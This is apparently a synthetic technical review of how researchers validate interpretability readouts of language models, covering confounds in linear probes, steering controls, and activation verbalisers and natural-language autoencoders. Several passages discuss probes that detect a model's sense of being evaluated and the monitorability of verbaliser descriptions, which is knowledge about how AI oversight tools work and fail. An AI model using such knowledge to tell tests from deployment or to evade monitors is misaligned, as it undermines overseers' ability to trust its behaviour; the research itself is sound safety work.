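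One of their supporting figures also looks wrong. They report that a classifier given only the number of options identified the type of reasoning 33.3% of the time. Only αNLI questions have two options, so a classifier that uses this feature gets all 250 abductive questions right. For the other 500, it can do no better than always guess one of the two remaining types, which is right for 250. Its accuracy should therefore be 500 out of 750, or 66.7%. Guessing the same type for every question gives 33.3%, which would happen if, for example, the recorded option count was the same throughout. The error doesn't affect the residual test, since the regression included the dataset anyway.

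The rise in accuracy with depth, from near chance in the early layers to 100% at layer 32, also doesn't suggest abstract reasoning. Every prompt ended with the same words, so the last token's state starts out identical for all questions. Attention has to bring in everything that differs between questions, including the layout.

Even where residualisation is appropriate, a linear probe that performs at chance on the residuals doesn't show that they carry no information. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) notes that nonlinear predictors may recover what a linear method has removed, and that a linear score can have an AUROC above chance even when both classes have the same average. For example, suppose one class has nine scores of 1 and one of −9, and the other has nine scores of −1 and one of 9. Both average 0, but a random member of the first class outranks a random member of the second 81%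 of the time, which is an AUROC of 0.81. Researchers should therefore also test the residuals with a nonlinear probe and report AUROC alongside accuracy.

Sahoo and colleagues also argue from the written reasoning. They compared each response with a description of each reasoning type, and the closest description matched the intended type in 42.5% of cases. They take this to mean that the model uses one largely uniform strategy. But 42.5% is nine points above chance, which is too large a gap to be luck over several hundred responses. The method also depends on three handwritten descriptions, and it could miss real differences in reasoning or pick up differences in topic.

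### Crossing format with the label

The remedy is to collect examples of every label in every format. Suppose one number in the hidden state is the sum of a format part (3 for benchmark layout, −3 for casual text) and a context part (2 for an evaluation, −2 for ordinary use). If all evaluations are benchmarks and all ordinary prompts are casual, the averages are 5 and −5. Subtracting the average for each format leaves 0 for both, which removes the context difference along with the format difference. With all four combinations, the averages are 5 for benchmark-style evaluations, −1 for casual evaluations, 1 for benchmark-style ordinary prompts and −5 for casual ordinary prompts. Subtracting the average for each format then leaves only the context part, which is 2 for both kinds of evaluation and −2 for both kinds of ordinary use.

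Devbunova (2026), in *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?*, built such a design for the sense of being tested. The prompts came from standard benchmarks, from real user conversations in a collection called ShareGPT, and from a set of dialogues called MuTual. To fill the fourth cell, DeepSeek-V3 rewrote ShareGPT requests as benchmark items. Linear probes on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct then classified each prompt as evaluation or deployment. The last two columns give the share that the probes called evaluation, at layer 24:

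| Prompts | Source | Probe trained on the usual two cells | Probe trained on all four |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluation, benchmark format | MMLU, ARC, GSM8K | 98.8% | 98.5% |
| Evaluation, casual format | First lines of MuTual dialogues | 0.0% | 100.0% |
| Deployment, casual format | ShareGPT | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Deployment, benchmark format | ShareGPT, rewritten | 94.5% | 7.2% |

The usual two cells are the first and the third, where format and context coincide. A probe trained on them classifies prompts in the other two almost entirely by format. Layout seems to matter more than tone, because rewriting the ShareGPT requests in formal academic prose, without the benchmark layout, left almost none of them classified as evaluations. Length doesn't explain the result either, because Devbunova sampled the casual requests to match the benchmark items in length. Before matching, the median was 113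 characters for the casual requests and 248 for the benchmark items.

The rewriting introduced an artefact because some rewritten items contained a filled-in answer, which benchmark questions don't have. The probe classified only 55% to 70% of the multiple-choice rewrites as evaluations before Devbunova removed the answers, and 94% to 95% afterwards. A researcher who hadn't read the generated prompts would have underestimated the effect of format.

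Training on all four cells cut the false positives to 7.2%, and Devbunova concludes that this probe has learned the underlying concept. The evidence for that is weak, because the test prompts were a held-out fifth of the same four collections and a probe could succeed by learning to recognise each collection. The MuTual prompts make this likely. Each is the opening line of a dialogue without its accompanying question, and nothing in such a line indicates a test, yet the probe classified every one as an evaluation. These lines were also shorter than the other prompts. Testing the probe on new collections in a third format, such as quiz questions embedded in emails, would show whether it transfers.

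The labels are also open to dispute. A user's request in the form of a four-option question looks like a test, and a model that represented being tested might well react to it as one. The 94.5% figure therefore shows only that the probe doesn't track where prompts came from. The model may still represent being tested, and Devbunova doesn't claim otherwise.

To compare types of reasoning, a crossed design could ask three questions about one set of facts: what must follow, what general rule the facts suggest, and what best explains them. Each question would appear both with four options and with a free answer. The topic and layout would then be the same for all three types, but the wording of the question would still differ, so each type would also need several phrasings.

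### The length of the prompt

Length needs its own baseline because it is a single number that often predicts the label. Di Cicco (2026), in *Code Correctness Is Linearly Decodable from LLM Hidden States Before Generation*, tested whether the hidden state at the last prompt token predicts that Qwen3-4B-Instruct will write a correct program. The model solved 40% of 444 programming problems on its first attempt. Di Cicco compared a probe on the raw states, a probe on states with prompt length regressed out, and a classifier that received only the prompt length:

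| Input to the classifier | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Raw hidden state | 0.881 |
| Hidden state without the linear effect of length | 0.842 |
| Prompt length alone | 0.657 |

Length alone predicts much better than chance, presumably because harder problems take longer to state. A study that reported an AUROC of 0.65 for a similar probe without a length baseline could have measured only length. Here the probe scores far above that baseline, and removing length lowers its AUROC by only 0.039.

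The regression removes only the linear effect of length, so the remaining state could still contain some other function of length, such as its square. Di Cicco therefore gave prompt length alone to three nonlinear models, and none scored above 0.657. Even if some information about length survived the regression, length alone can't account for 0.842.

Di Cicco limited each response to 1,024 tokens, so the probe may partly predict whether a solution fits within that limit. The problems also come from three difficulty tiers, and detecting the tier could raise the AUROC, much as detecting easy problems did for Campos and colleagues. Computing the AUROC within each tier would test this. The correction could also have removed real signal, because if the model represents long problems as hard, that information is relevant to whether it will succeed.

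A more demanding baseline uses the whole text instead of its length. Braun (2026), in *Excess Separability*, sets a precondition for probes that look for benchmark questions a model has memorised. If the model has memorised neither of two sets of questions, it should be impossible to tell from the text alone which set a question came from. Similarly, for a reasoning probe, a classifier that reads only the text should fail to predict the label, or the probe should clearly beat it.

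Braun's results also show that correcting for surface differences can add uncertainty. The method subtracts an estimate of how much separation those differences would cause by themselves. Across random splits of the data, that estimate varied 1.30 to 1.56 times as much as the chance distribution used for the significance test. Including this variation raised the p-value of the one apparently significant result from 0.0075 to 0.0745. Researchers who correct a readout should therefore repeat the correction on every split, as Di Cicco did, and include its variability in the final uncertainty.

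### The length of the response

Response length is harder to handle because it is itself a product of the reasoning. Gjølbye, Hansen and Koyejo (2026), in *Reasoning Models Don't Just Think Longer, They Move Differently*, followed the hidden state at every tenth token of a response and measured how directly it moved from start to finish:

$$D=\frac{\lVert h_T-h_0\rVert}{\sum_{t=1}^{T}\lVert h_t-h_{t-1}\rVert}$$

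Directness is the distance between the first and last states divided by the length of the path between them, so a straight path has a directness of 1. Longer paths tend to be less direct whatever the model is doing. If every step had length 1 and a direction unrelated to the others, the distance covered after $T$ steps would be about $\sqrt{T}$ and the directness about $1/\sqrt{T}$, which is 0.1 after 100 steps and 0.05 after 400.

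Harder problems lead to longer responses, whose paths look less direct because of their length alone. On competitive programming problems, the median correlation between difficulty and directness was −0.73 across six reasoning-trained models. Gjølbye and colleagues then regressed directness on the logarithm of response length and correlated the residuals with difficulty. The median became +0.41, so after correcting for length, harder problems had more direct paths. For comparable models without reasoning training, the corrected median was −0.04.

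The raw figure is clearly unusable, but the corrected one is provisional. The contrast between the two groups of models was much smaller in mathematics (+0.05 against −0.11) and almost absent for logic puzzles about whether a set of conditions can all hold (+0.26 against +0.24). The form of the correction also matters. Gjølbye and colleagues compared the directness results under three other corrections with their main ones:

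| Alternative correction | Agreement with the main results |
|---|---|
| Regression on 1/√length | 0.96 |
| Logarithm of directness on logarithm of length | −0.003 |
| Comparison within groups of similar length | −0.62 |

Comparing responses of similar length requires the fewest assumptions about how length affects directness, and its results differed most from those of the main correction. Gjølbye and colleagues report that reasoning-trained models still differed from the others on programming problems under all four methods, though by varying amounts. They regard a second measure, the variability of the path's curvature, as more stable, but its median for the reasoning-trained models ranged from −0.50 to −0.02 across the four methods.

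No correction can fully separate the effects of difficulty and length when the two rise together. If every hard problem had a long response and every easy one a short response, regressing out length would also remove the effect of difficulty. Researchers can instead measure the same number of tokens in every response, say the first 500. This makes all paths equally long, but it excludes shorter responses and leaves later tokens unmeasured.

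### Position and drift

A probe applied throughout a response can also succeed by detecting how far the response has progressed. In *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers*, patching succeeded more often with states from early in the written reasoning than with later ones. Suppose patching succeeds with 40% of early states and 10% of late states, and there are equal numbers of each. Then 80% of the successful states are early, compared with 40% of the failed ones. A probe that detects only whether a state is early or late would predict patching success with an AUROC of 0.70, even though it can't distinguish successful from failed states within either stage.

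The study used two sets of artificial labels to measure how much position contributes to a probe's score. The first set gave all states at the same position one random label, so a probe can learn the labels only by recognising positions. The second set shuffled the real labels among the states at each position. This keeps each position's success rate but makes it random which questions are labelled successful, so a probe can do no better than predict the position's rate. Subtracting the score on the shuffled labels from the score on the real labels shows how well the probe separates successful from failed states at the same position.

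*Beneath the Surface of Chains-of-Thought* (2026) studies probes that label parts of a model's reasoning by operation, such as extracting information or giving the final answer. To test position directly, the researchers divided each response into 50 equal intervals and trained a classifier only on which intervals each passage occupied. Position alone was informative, especially for extraction and final answers, which tend to come at predictable points. The hidden-state probe still did better for every operation in all three models. Position therefore doesn't fully explain the probe's performance, but the probe may also respond to typical phrases such as "the answer is", which a position baseline can't detect.

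Progress through the template likewise only partly explained why the answer preference was readable in the parity experiment. But hidden states also change during a response in ways that position doesn't explain. *Reasoning as State Transition* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026), from a different group than the parity experiment, trained probes to predict the correct answer before and after the written reasoning. For an instruction-tuned model, the two sets of predictions correlated at only 0.13 to 0.30 across three difficult true-or-false tasks. Errors in the early probes would lower these correlations, so the correlations may exaggerate how much the hidden states changed. Still, a reading from one stage of a response is a poor substitute for a reading from another.

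Zhang, Li and colleagues tested whether the change came from the content of the reasoning or only from the extra tokens. They replaced the reasoning with a string of dots or with reasoning about an unrelated problem, each as long as the original. Neither made the correct answer easier to read out. This control suits any readout that rises during a response, because one that rises equally over meaningless text tracks length.

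They also trained probes on a model with random parameters, which can't have learned to reason. On most tasks these probes did little better than guessing, but on two of the three difficulty levels of a multiple-choice deduction task they reached 55% and 57%, where guessing gives 25%. Probes on the pre-trained model reached 100% on both levels, so its states clearly held more information. But the text and the probe's own training were enough to produce a good part of that score, so comparing the 100% only with guessing would overstate what the model contributed.

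### Cue words

Reasoning text is full of words such as "wait", "therefore" and "let us consider", and a readout may respond to these words alone. Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?*, tested this for a popular readout, the sparse autoencoder, which is a small network that rewrites a hidden state as a combination of a few features from a long learned list. Researchers often call a feature a "reasoning feature" if it is more active on written reasoning than on other text.

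A sparse autoencoder may miss reasoning that is spread over many directions, because its training penalizes each feature it uses and so tends to remove small components. Suppose a cue word contributes 1 along one direction, while the reasoning contributes the same total length spread evenly over 100 directions, or 0.1 along each. A penalty that removes everything below 0.2 would keep the cue and discard all of the reasoning.

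For each combination of model, layer and reasoning dataset, Ma and colleagues took the 100 features that best separated reasoning from web text. They inserted a few of the words that activate each feature most strongly into web text, and between 45% and 90% of the features became significantly more active. This range includes weak effects, and they scored each feature by its strongest response across several kinds of insertion, which makes a positive result easier to get. Large effects, of at least 0.8 standard deviations, appeared in 23% to 66% of the features in their main models.

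They examined 248 of the features that had not responded to inserted words. Another language model, Gemini 3 Pro, guessed what each feature detected. It then wrote text that contained no reasoning but should activate the feature, and paraphrased real reasoning in ways that should not activate it. None of the features met the criteria for a genuine reasoning feature. Many responded to openings such as "Let's break down" or to the formal phrasing of textbook problems.

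This second test is severe, because Gemini had up to ten rounds to find counterexamples. A feature that tracked reasoning well but imperfectly would probably fail too. Running the same procedure on a feature of known meaning, such as one for French text, would show whether any feature can pass. Ma and colleagues limit their conclusion to single features and don't rule out that reasoning is spread over many of them. A linear probe combines the whole hidden state, so it might do better, but it can fail in the same way. Any probe can easily be tested by inserting cue words into unrelated text and by paraphrasing real reasoning without them.

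### Steering against random directions

If steering along a direction changes a model's answers, researchers need to check whether steering equally strongly in other directions would do the same. Sahoo and colleagues took questions that a model had answered wrongly and steered it along the difference between its average states for two types of reasoning. The model then answered 40.0% of the questions correctly, compared with an average of 31.7% when steered along 20 random directions of equal length.

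Without the comparison, 40% would look impressive. Under greedy decoding, the unsteered model would repeat its wrong answers and score 0% on these questions, so any disturbance can only raise the score. When a question has two or four options, a changed answer is often right by luck.

Five of the 20 random directions did at least as well as the intended one, which gives p = (5 + 1)/(20 + 1) = 0.286. Sahoo and colleagues take this to confirm that the direction has no function in reasoning, but the test is too small to show that. It used at most 15 questions, so the two accuracies differ by little more than one question. With 20 random directions, the lowest possible p is 1/21, or 0.048, so the intended direction had to beat all of them to be significant at the 0.05 level. Reaching p = 0.01 would take at least 99 random directions.

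*Narrative Lookahead in LLMs* (2026) reports a direction that passes a comparison with a random one. The researchers pushed a model towards or away from story events labelled "social". At one strength, a random direction lowered the frequency of these events by 6.6 percentage points. Relative to that random direction, the intended one raised the frequency by 23.7 points when pushed one way and lowered it by 17.8 points when pushed the other. These opposite effects are good evidence that the direction matters, though a single random direction is a weak basis for comparison.

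*Contextual Linear Activation Steering of Language Models* (2026) describes a method that learns how strongly to steer in each context. With this method, random directions were competitive with learned ones on six of 11 tasks, including grade-school mathematics. Much of the benefit can therefore come from the learned strength, so successful steering doesn't by itself show that the direction is a valid readout. A direction built from the same prompts with shuffled labels, as in Noël's work on the sense of being tested, is a stricter control than a random one.

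### Choosing among the controls

Each control can discard real signal together with the confound, so the result that should count against a readout differs from one to the next:

| Control | What it removes | Real signal it may also remove | Result that counts against the readout |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regressing out the dataset | Average differences between datasets | Any reasoning that differs between datasets | Chance accuracy, but only if every dataset contains every label |
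| Crossing format with label | The link between layout and label | A model's justified use of layout as evidence | Errors that follow the format |
| Regressing out prompt length | The linear effect of length | Difficulty that comes with longer problems | A score no better than chance after the correction |
| Matching response length | Differences due to longer output | Effects of difficulty that work through longer reasoning | An effect that vanishes or reverses at equal length |
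| Shuffling labels within positions | Differences between questions at the same position | Progress, when subtracted as a baseline | Shuffled labels score as well as real ones |
| Same-length filler text | The meaning of the reasoning | None, since it is a comparison | The reading rises as much over filler |
| Inserting and paraphrasing cue words | The link between reasoning and its usual wording | Reasoning that paraphrasing accidentally changes | Cue words alone trigger the reading, or paraphrases silence it |
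| Steering along random directions | The general effect of disturbing the model | Effects that many directions share | Random directions work as well in a large enough test |

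## Readouts that describe a state in words

A probe returns a number or label for a property that the researcher chose in advance. An activation verbaliser is a language model that describes the hidden state in free text, so it might reveal something that no one thought to build a probe for. But a language model can write plausible text about almost anything, so a convincing description is not by itself evidence about the state.

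### How a state becomes text

The simplest methods, Patchscopes and SelfIE, copy a hidden state from the model under study into a second model while it processes an interpretation prompt such as "The name of the city is". The second model continues the prompt as if it had computed the state itself. This needs no training if the two models are identical. Latent Interpretation Tuning (LIT) instead fine-tunes the second model to answer questions about the states of all tokens at one layer, and activation oracles extend this to arbitrary questions.

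A natural-language autoencoder drops the question and adds a test. Its verbaliser turns one hidden state $h$ into a short text $d$, and a third model, the reconstructor, has to recover the state from that text alone. Training reduces the squared error

$$L=\lVert h-\hat{h}(d)\rVert^2$$

*Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) describes a reconstructor that is a copy of the target model, truncated after the layer that produced $h$. It processes the description inside a fixed prompt, and an affine map converts its state at the last token into the estimate $\hat{h}$.

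A low reconstruction error shows that the text identifies the state, but the text can still be false. Suppose a verbaliser always described odd totals as even and even totals as odd. A reconstructor trained alongside it could learn the reversed code and recover every state perfectly. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) cites an earlier decoder whose descriptions matched the right state among 1,000 candidates 95.7% of the time, although linear probes classified the same states better.

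The description can also include content that comes from the method rather than from the state. If a state shows that the prompt mentions Japan, the describing model can add "yen" from its own knowledge. It might also recover most of a mathematics problem from the state, solve it, and present its own steps as the target model's. An interpretation prompt that asks about a city makes the describing model more likely to name one. Autoencoders receive no question, but their training starts from Claude-written summaries of the preceding text, which probably encourages them to describe the document more than the computation.

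### Testing for privileged information

Information about a model is privileged if it is available from the model's internal states but not from its inputs and outputs. Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues (2025), in *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?*, tested whether verbalisers provide any. They began with a task from earlier work, in which the verbaliser names, for example, a country's currency or an athlete's sport. As a control, they gave the same model the original text and the question but no hidden states. The average accuracy over six categories was:

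| Method | Llama 3.1 8B | Ministral 8B |
|---|---|---|
| LIT | 64% | 61% |
| Patchscopes | 38% | 27% |
| Text only | 64% | 68% |

The control did at least as well on average, so a high score on this task is not evidence of privileged information. The verbalisers may still have used the states, and LIT beat the control on both athlete categories for Llama. But LIT is also trained to answer briefly, which helps when an answer counts only if it appears within the first 20 tokens.

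Li and colleagues then tested whether a verbaliser could work from a recovered prompt alone. They trained a separate model to reconstruct the input text from Llama's hidden states, and gave only that reconstruction to an ordinary Llama model. When the reconstruction used the states of all tokens, the ordinary model's average accuracy was again 64%. The states therefore contain enough of the prompt to explain LIT's average score.

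A stricter test needs facts that the target knows and the verbaliser doesn't. The researchers fine-tuned target models on biographies of invented people. In one version, a person's attributes fitted the stereotypes suggested by the name. A second version shuffled the attributes, and a third, called Fantasy, used made-up names and attributes. For Llama, the accuracy on a person's country of origin was:

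| Biographies | Text only | Patchscopes | LIT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stereotyped | 36% | 17% | 72% |
| Shuffled | 2% | 9% | 3% |
| Fantasy | 0% | 0% | 0% |

LIT does well in the first row, but not when the answer can no longer be guessed from the name. When the verbalisers were given states from the target model trained on shuffled biographies, their answers matched the original stereotyped attributes better than they matched the attributes the target had learned.

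In the last experiments, the describing model had learned about the Fantasy people, and each attribute had at most ten possible values. Averaged over six attributes, LIT was right 24% of the time and Patchscopes 35% when the target had also learned about them, compared with 27% and 37% when it had not. The simplest explanation is that the describing model recovered the name from the state and supplied the attribute from what it had learned itself.

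Even a faithful verbaliser could have scored above zero in the second case, contrary to what Li and colleagues say, because guessing among ten equally common values is right 10% of the time and Patchscopes gets several attempts per question. The comparison between the two cases is stronger evidence, since the target's knowledge did not raise the scores at all. However, a linear probe trained on the states of the knowledgeable target also averaged only 25%, so those states may have held too little readable information about the attributes for any verbaliser to do well.

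### Changing the constants in a problem

Li and colleagues tested question-answering methods on models with eight billion parameters. In 2026, autoencoders for three open-weight models (Qwen2.5 7B, Gemma 3 27B and Llama 3.3 70B) were tested to see whether their descriptions reveal reasoning steps that the models never write down. The models had to answer about 900 school competition problems immediately, and the autoencoders' verbalisers described the state at the last token before the answer.

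The researchers first compared each autoencoder's error with that of a fixed guess, the average state $\bar{h}$:

$$R=\frac{\text{mean}\,\lVert\hat{h}-h\rVert^2}{\text{mean}\,\lVert\bar{h}-h\rVert^2}$$

The researchers scaled the vectors to compare only their directions. If $R$ is above 1, the fixed guess is closer to the true state than the autoencoder's reconstruction is. Across different problems, $R$ was above 1 only with Qwen2.5. The researchers then took a problem about how many cans of soup a dollar buys and varied only the price. For these variants, $R$ was above 1 for all three autoencoders, so changing the price altered the state by less than the autoencoders' error.

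An autoencoder can still register such a change. Suppose two variants have the states (−1, 0) and (1, 0), and the reconstructions are (−1, 2) and (1, 2). Using the average state, (0, 0), as the estimate for each variant gives a squared error of 1, while the reconstructions give a squared error of 4. $R$ is therefore 4, even though the reconstructions follow the change exactly and are wrong only by a constant. In the soup test, Gemma's autoencoder clearly detected the changes, Llama's showed weaker signs of doing so, and Qwen2.5's apparently did not. Subtracting the average error over the variants before computing $R$ would show how much of the error is constant.

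The researchers also had Claude Opus 4.7 grade the descriptions. Qwen2.5's were much worse than the others. On the 123 easiest problems, of which Gemma and Llama each solved 45, the results were:

| The description | Gemma, solved | Gemma, failed | Llama, solved | Llama, failed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mentions the model's answer | 84% | 47% | 78% | 38% |
| Singles that answer out | 42% | 0% | 44% | 10% |
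| Hints at reasoning that leads to it | 76% | 14% | 60% | 21% |
| Resembles a chain of thought | 16% | 1% | 16% | 0% |

The last two rows are less certain than the first two, because repeated gradings agreed less often about reasoning than about answers.

Plausible guessing would produce the gap between solved and failed problems. A describing model that recovers the problem and guesses the answer can easily invent steps towards a correct answer, but the particular mistake behind a wrong one would be hard to invent. To test how well guessing alone can work, the researchers had Claude Sonnet 4.6 write imitation descriptions from only the problem statement. A single imitation usually gave a worse reconstruction than the real description, but the best of ten gave one as good. Choosing the best of ten uses some information from the state, because the choice depends on which reconstruction is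 closest to it.

One description seemed to expose a real mistake. Gemma was asked for the smallest $n$ for which $2^n+1$ and $2^n-1$ are both composite, and it answered 561 instead of 6. The description mentioned Carmichael numbers, a type of composite number that passes a common test for primes, and the smallest of these is 561. The researchers edited the mistake out of the description, reconstructed a state from each version, and steered Gemma along the difference between the two states. Gemma then answered 6. But Claude Opus guessed the same mistake without seeing the description. Over 65 similar cases, steering with a problem's own edit corrected 11 answers and steering with another problem's edit corrected 10, so the corrections often needed only some disturbance to the state, as with random directions.

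An activation oracle for Qwen3 8B wrote clearer explanations, but they were no easier to trust. When it could read the target model's states on the problem text, it often produced a convincing solution, apparently just as often when the target's own answer was badly wrong. In another setup, the target correctly worked out that 128 students in teams of at most eight need 16 teams, but the oracle described dividing 32 people into four groups, a coherent solution to a different problem. The oracle's output also depended heavily on the question it was asked, and one wording worked far better than close variants.

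The verbalisers' scores may be low partly because they read a layer about two thirds of the way through the model, where the answer may not exist yet. Linear probes predicted the first token of Gemma's answer with about 80% accuracy at the last layer, but at the autoencoder's layer they did no better than always guessing "1". The probes had little training data, so this is only tentative evidence that the information was missing.

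### Evidence that the state matters

The best evidence that a description can depend on more than the prompt comes from models fine-tuned to hint at a secret word without saying it. In *Selecting the Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders*, Torrielli, Barmina and colleagues (2026) used 12 such models, three from each of four base models, with "moon", "ship" or "snow" as the secret word. They described the fine-tuned models' states with the autoencoders made for the base models, without retraining the autoencoders.

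The prompts contained none of the three words and were identical for the three models from one base. Within this shared text, the descriptions named a secret word at the following shares of token positions:

| Base model | The model's own word | Another model's word |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 12.2% | 2.8% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 22.2% | 0.3% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 25.3% | 0.0% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 13.5% | 0.3% |

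The prompt and the verbaliser were the same for all three models, so neither recovering the prompt nor the verbaliser's own knowledge can explain this difference. The information must have come from the states.

The descriptions were still unreliable in other ways. At one token of a prompt asking for the secret word, the description for the "moon" model got the word right but mentioned a moon trivia quiz that was not in the prompt. A secret word is easier to find than a step of reasoning because it is relevant throughout the conversation, whereas an intermediate sum may matter at only a few tokens. This may be why Torrielli and colleagues succeeded where Li and colleagues' verbalisers failed on shuffled biographies, though the two studies also used different methods.

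For reasoning itself, a narrower kind of reader has given better results. Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Calibrated Reading of Latent Reasoning and Communication*, studied two small models trained to reason in six hidden steps instead of in text. Their reader, a small transformer, receives the hidden states, a question and a list of candidate answers, but not the original problem. It gives each candidate a probability and writes no description. In one task, it had to pick the model's final answer from four options:

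| Reader | GPT-2 model | LLaMA 1B model |
|---|---|---|
| Question and options, with zeroed states | 35.9% | 39.1% |
| Linear probe | 53.4% | 54.0% |
| Wang and colleagues' reader | 76.1% | 72.1% |
| Trained verbaliser with 1.7 billion parameters | 76.8% | Not tested |

Setting the states to zero still left accuracy above the 25% expected from guessing, because some options are more likely answers than others. Permuting the states also left only this advantage. Accuracy with the real states was higher than with these controls by about 40 percentage points for the GPT-2 model and 33 for the LLaMA model.

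The reader also can't have succeeded just by recovering the problem and solving it. The GPT-2 model solved only about 42% of the test problems, so a reader that always chose the correct solution would have matched the model's answer only about that often. The same result on problems the model always solves would be weaker evidence that the reader was reading the model's own reasoning.

The reader was somewhat sensitive to how its question was worded. For the GPT-2 model, accuracy fell from 76.1% to 72.4% on wordings that the reader had not seen in training. With a pretrained text encoder, it fell only from 76.2% to 75.8%, so better language processing may remove most of this sensitivity. The reader separated easy problems from hard ones well, but it could barely distinguish between alternative continuations of the same problem. Its ranking of their estimated chances of success had a correlation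 of only about 0.1 with the measured rates.

### Checks for a description

The most direct check is to change the state while keeping the text fixed. With unchanged weights, the same text always produces the same states, so researchers need either a fine-tuned copy of the target or an intervention inside it. In the parity task, they could give the target the numbers 2, 3, 4 and 5, overwrite one early state with a state from a problem with an odd total, and describe a later state. If the target now answers "no", a faithful description should give an odd total, while one based on the visible prompt should still give 14. The inserted state may also carry details of the other prompt, so a fine-tuned copy is the cleaner option. *Verbalizing Multi-Token Concepts in LLMs* (2026) uses a weaker check that needs neither. It keeps the candidate descriptions fixed and changes only the source state. This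 shows whether the ranking responds to the state, but the ranking may change only because the new state carries information about a different prompt.

Changing one number in a problem tests whether a description is detailed enough to track the calculation. If a sum includes 5 and totals 14, replacing the 5 with 6 changes the total to 15 and its parity from even to odd. Replacing the 5 with 7 changes the total to 16 but leaves the parity even. If the description is only "an addition problem" in all three cases, it is too coarse to reveal the calculation. Even if the descriptions include the right totals, the describing model may have done the sums itself.

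Comparing the verbaliser with a reader that sees only the prompt helps to show whether the verbaliser's descriptions draw on the target's state or only on the prompt. The prompt-only reader should be the same language model as the verbaliser, with the same training in writing descriptions and the same number of attempts. Problems that the target gets wrong are the most informative, because a prompt-only reader will tend to give the correct steps. If the verbaliser gives the target's actual wrong intermediate result more often than the prompt-only reader does, that is evidence that it reads the state.

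Researchers should ask the describing model several versions of the question about the same state, including some with a false premise, such as "Why is the total odd?" when it is even. They should also ask each version with the state set to zero to see what the question alone produces. *Faithful Activation Verbalization* (2026) proposes a different safeguard. It generates a text from the state before any question is asked, then evaluates that text. The question then can't influence the description, although it can still influence how someone interprets it.
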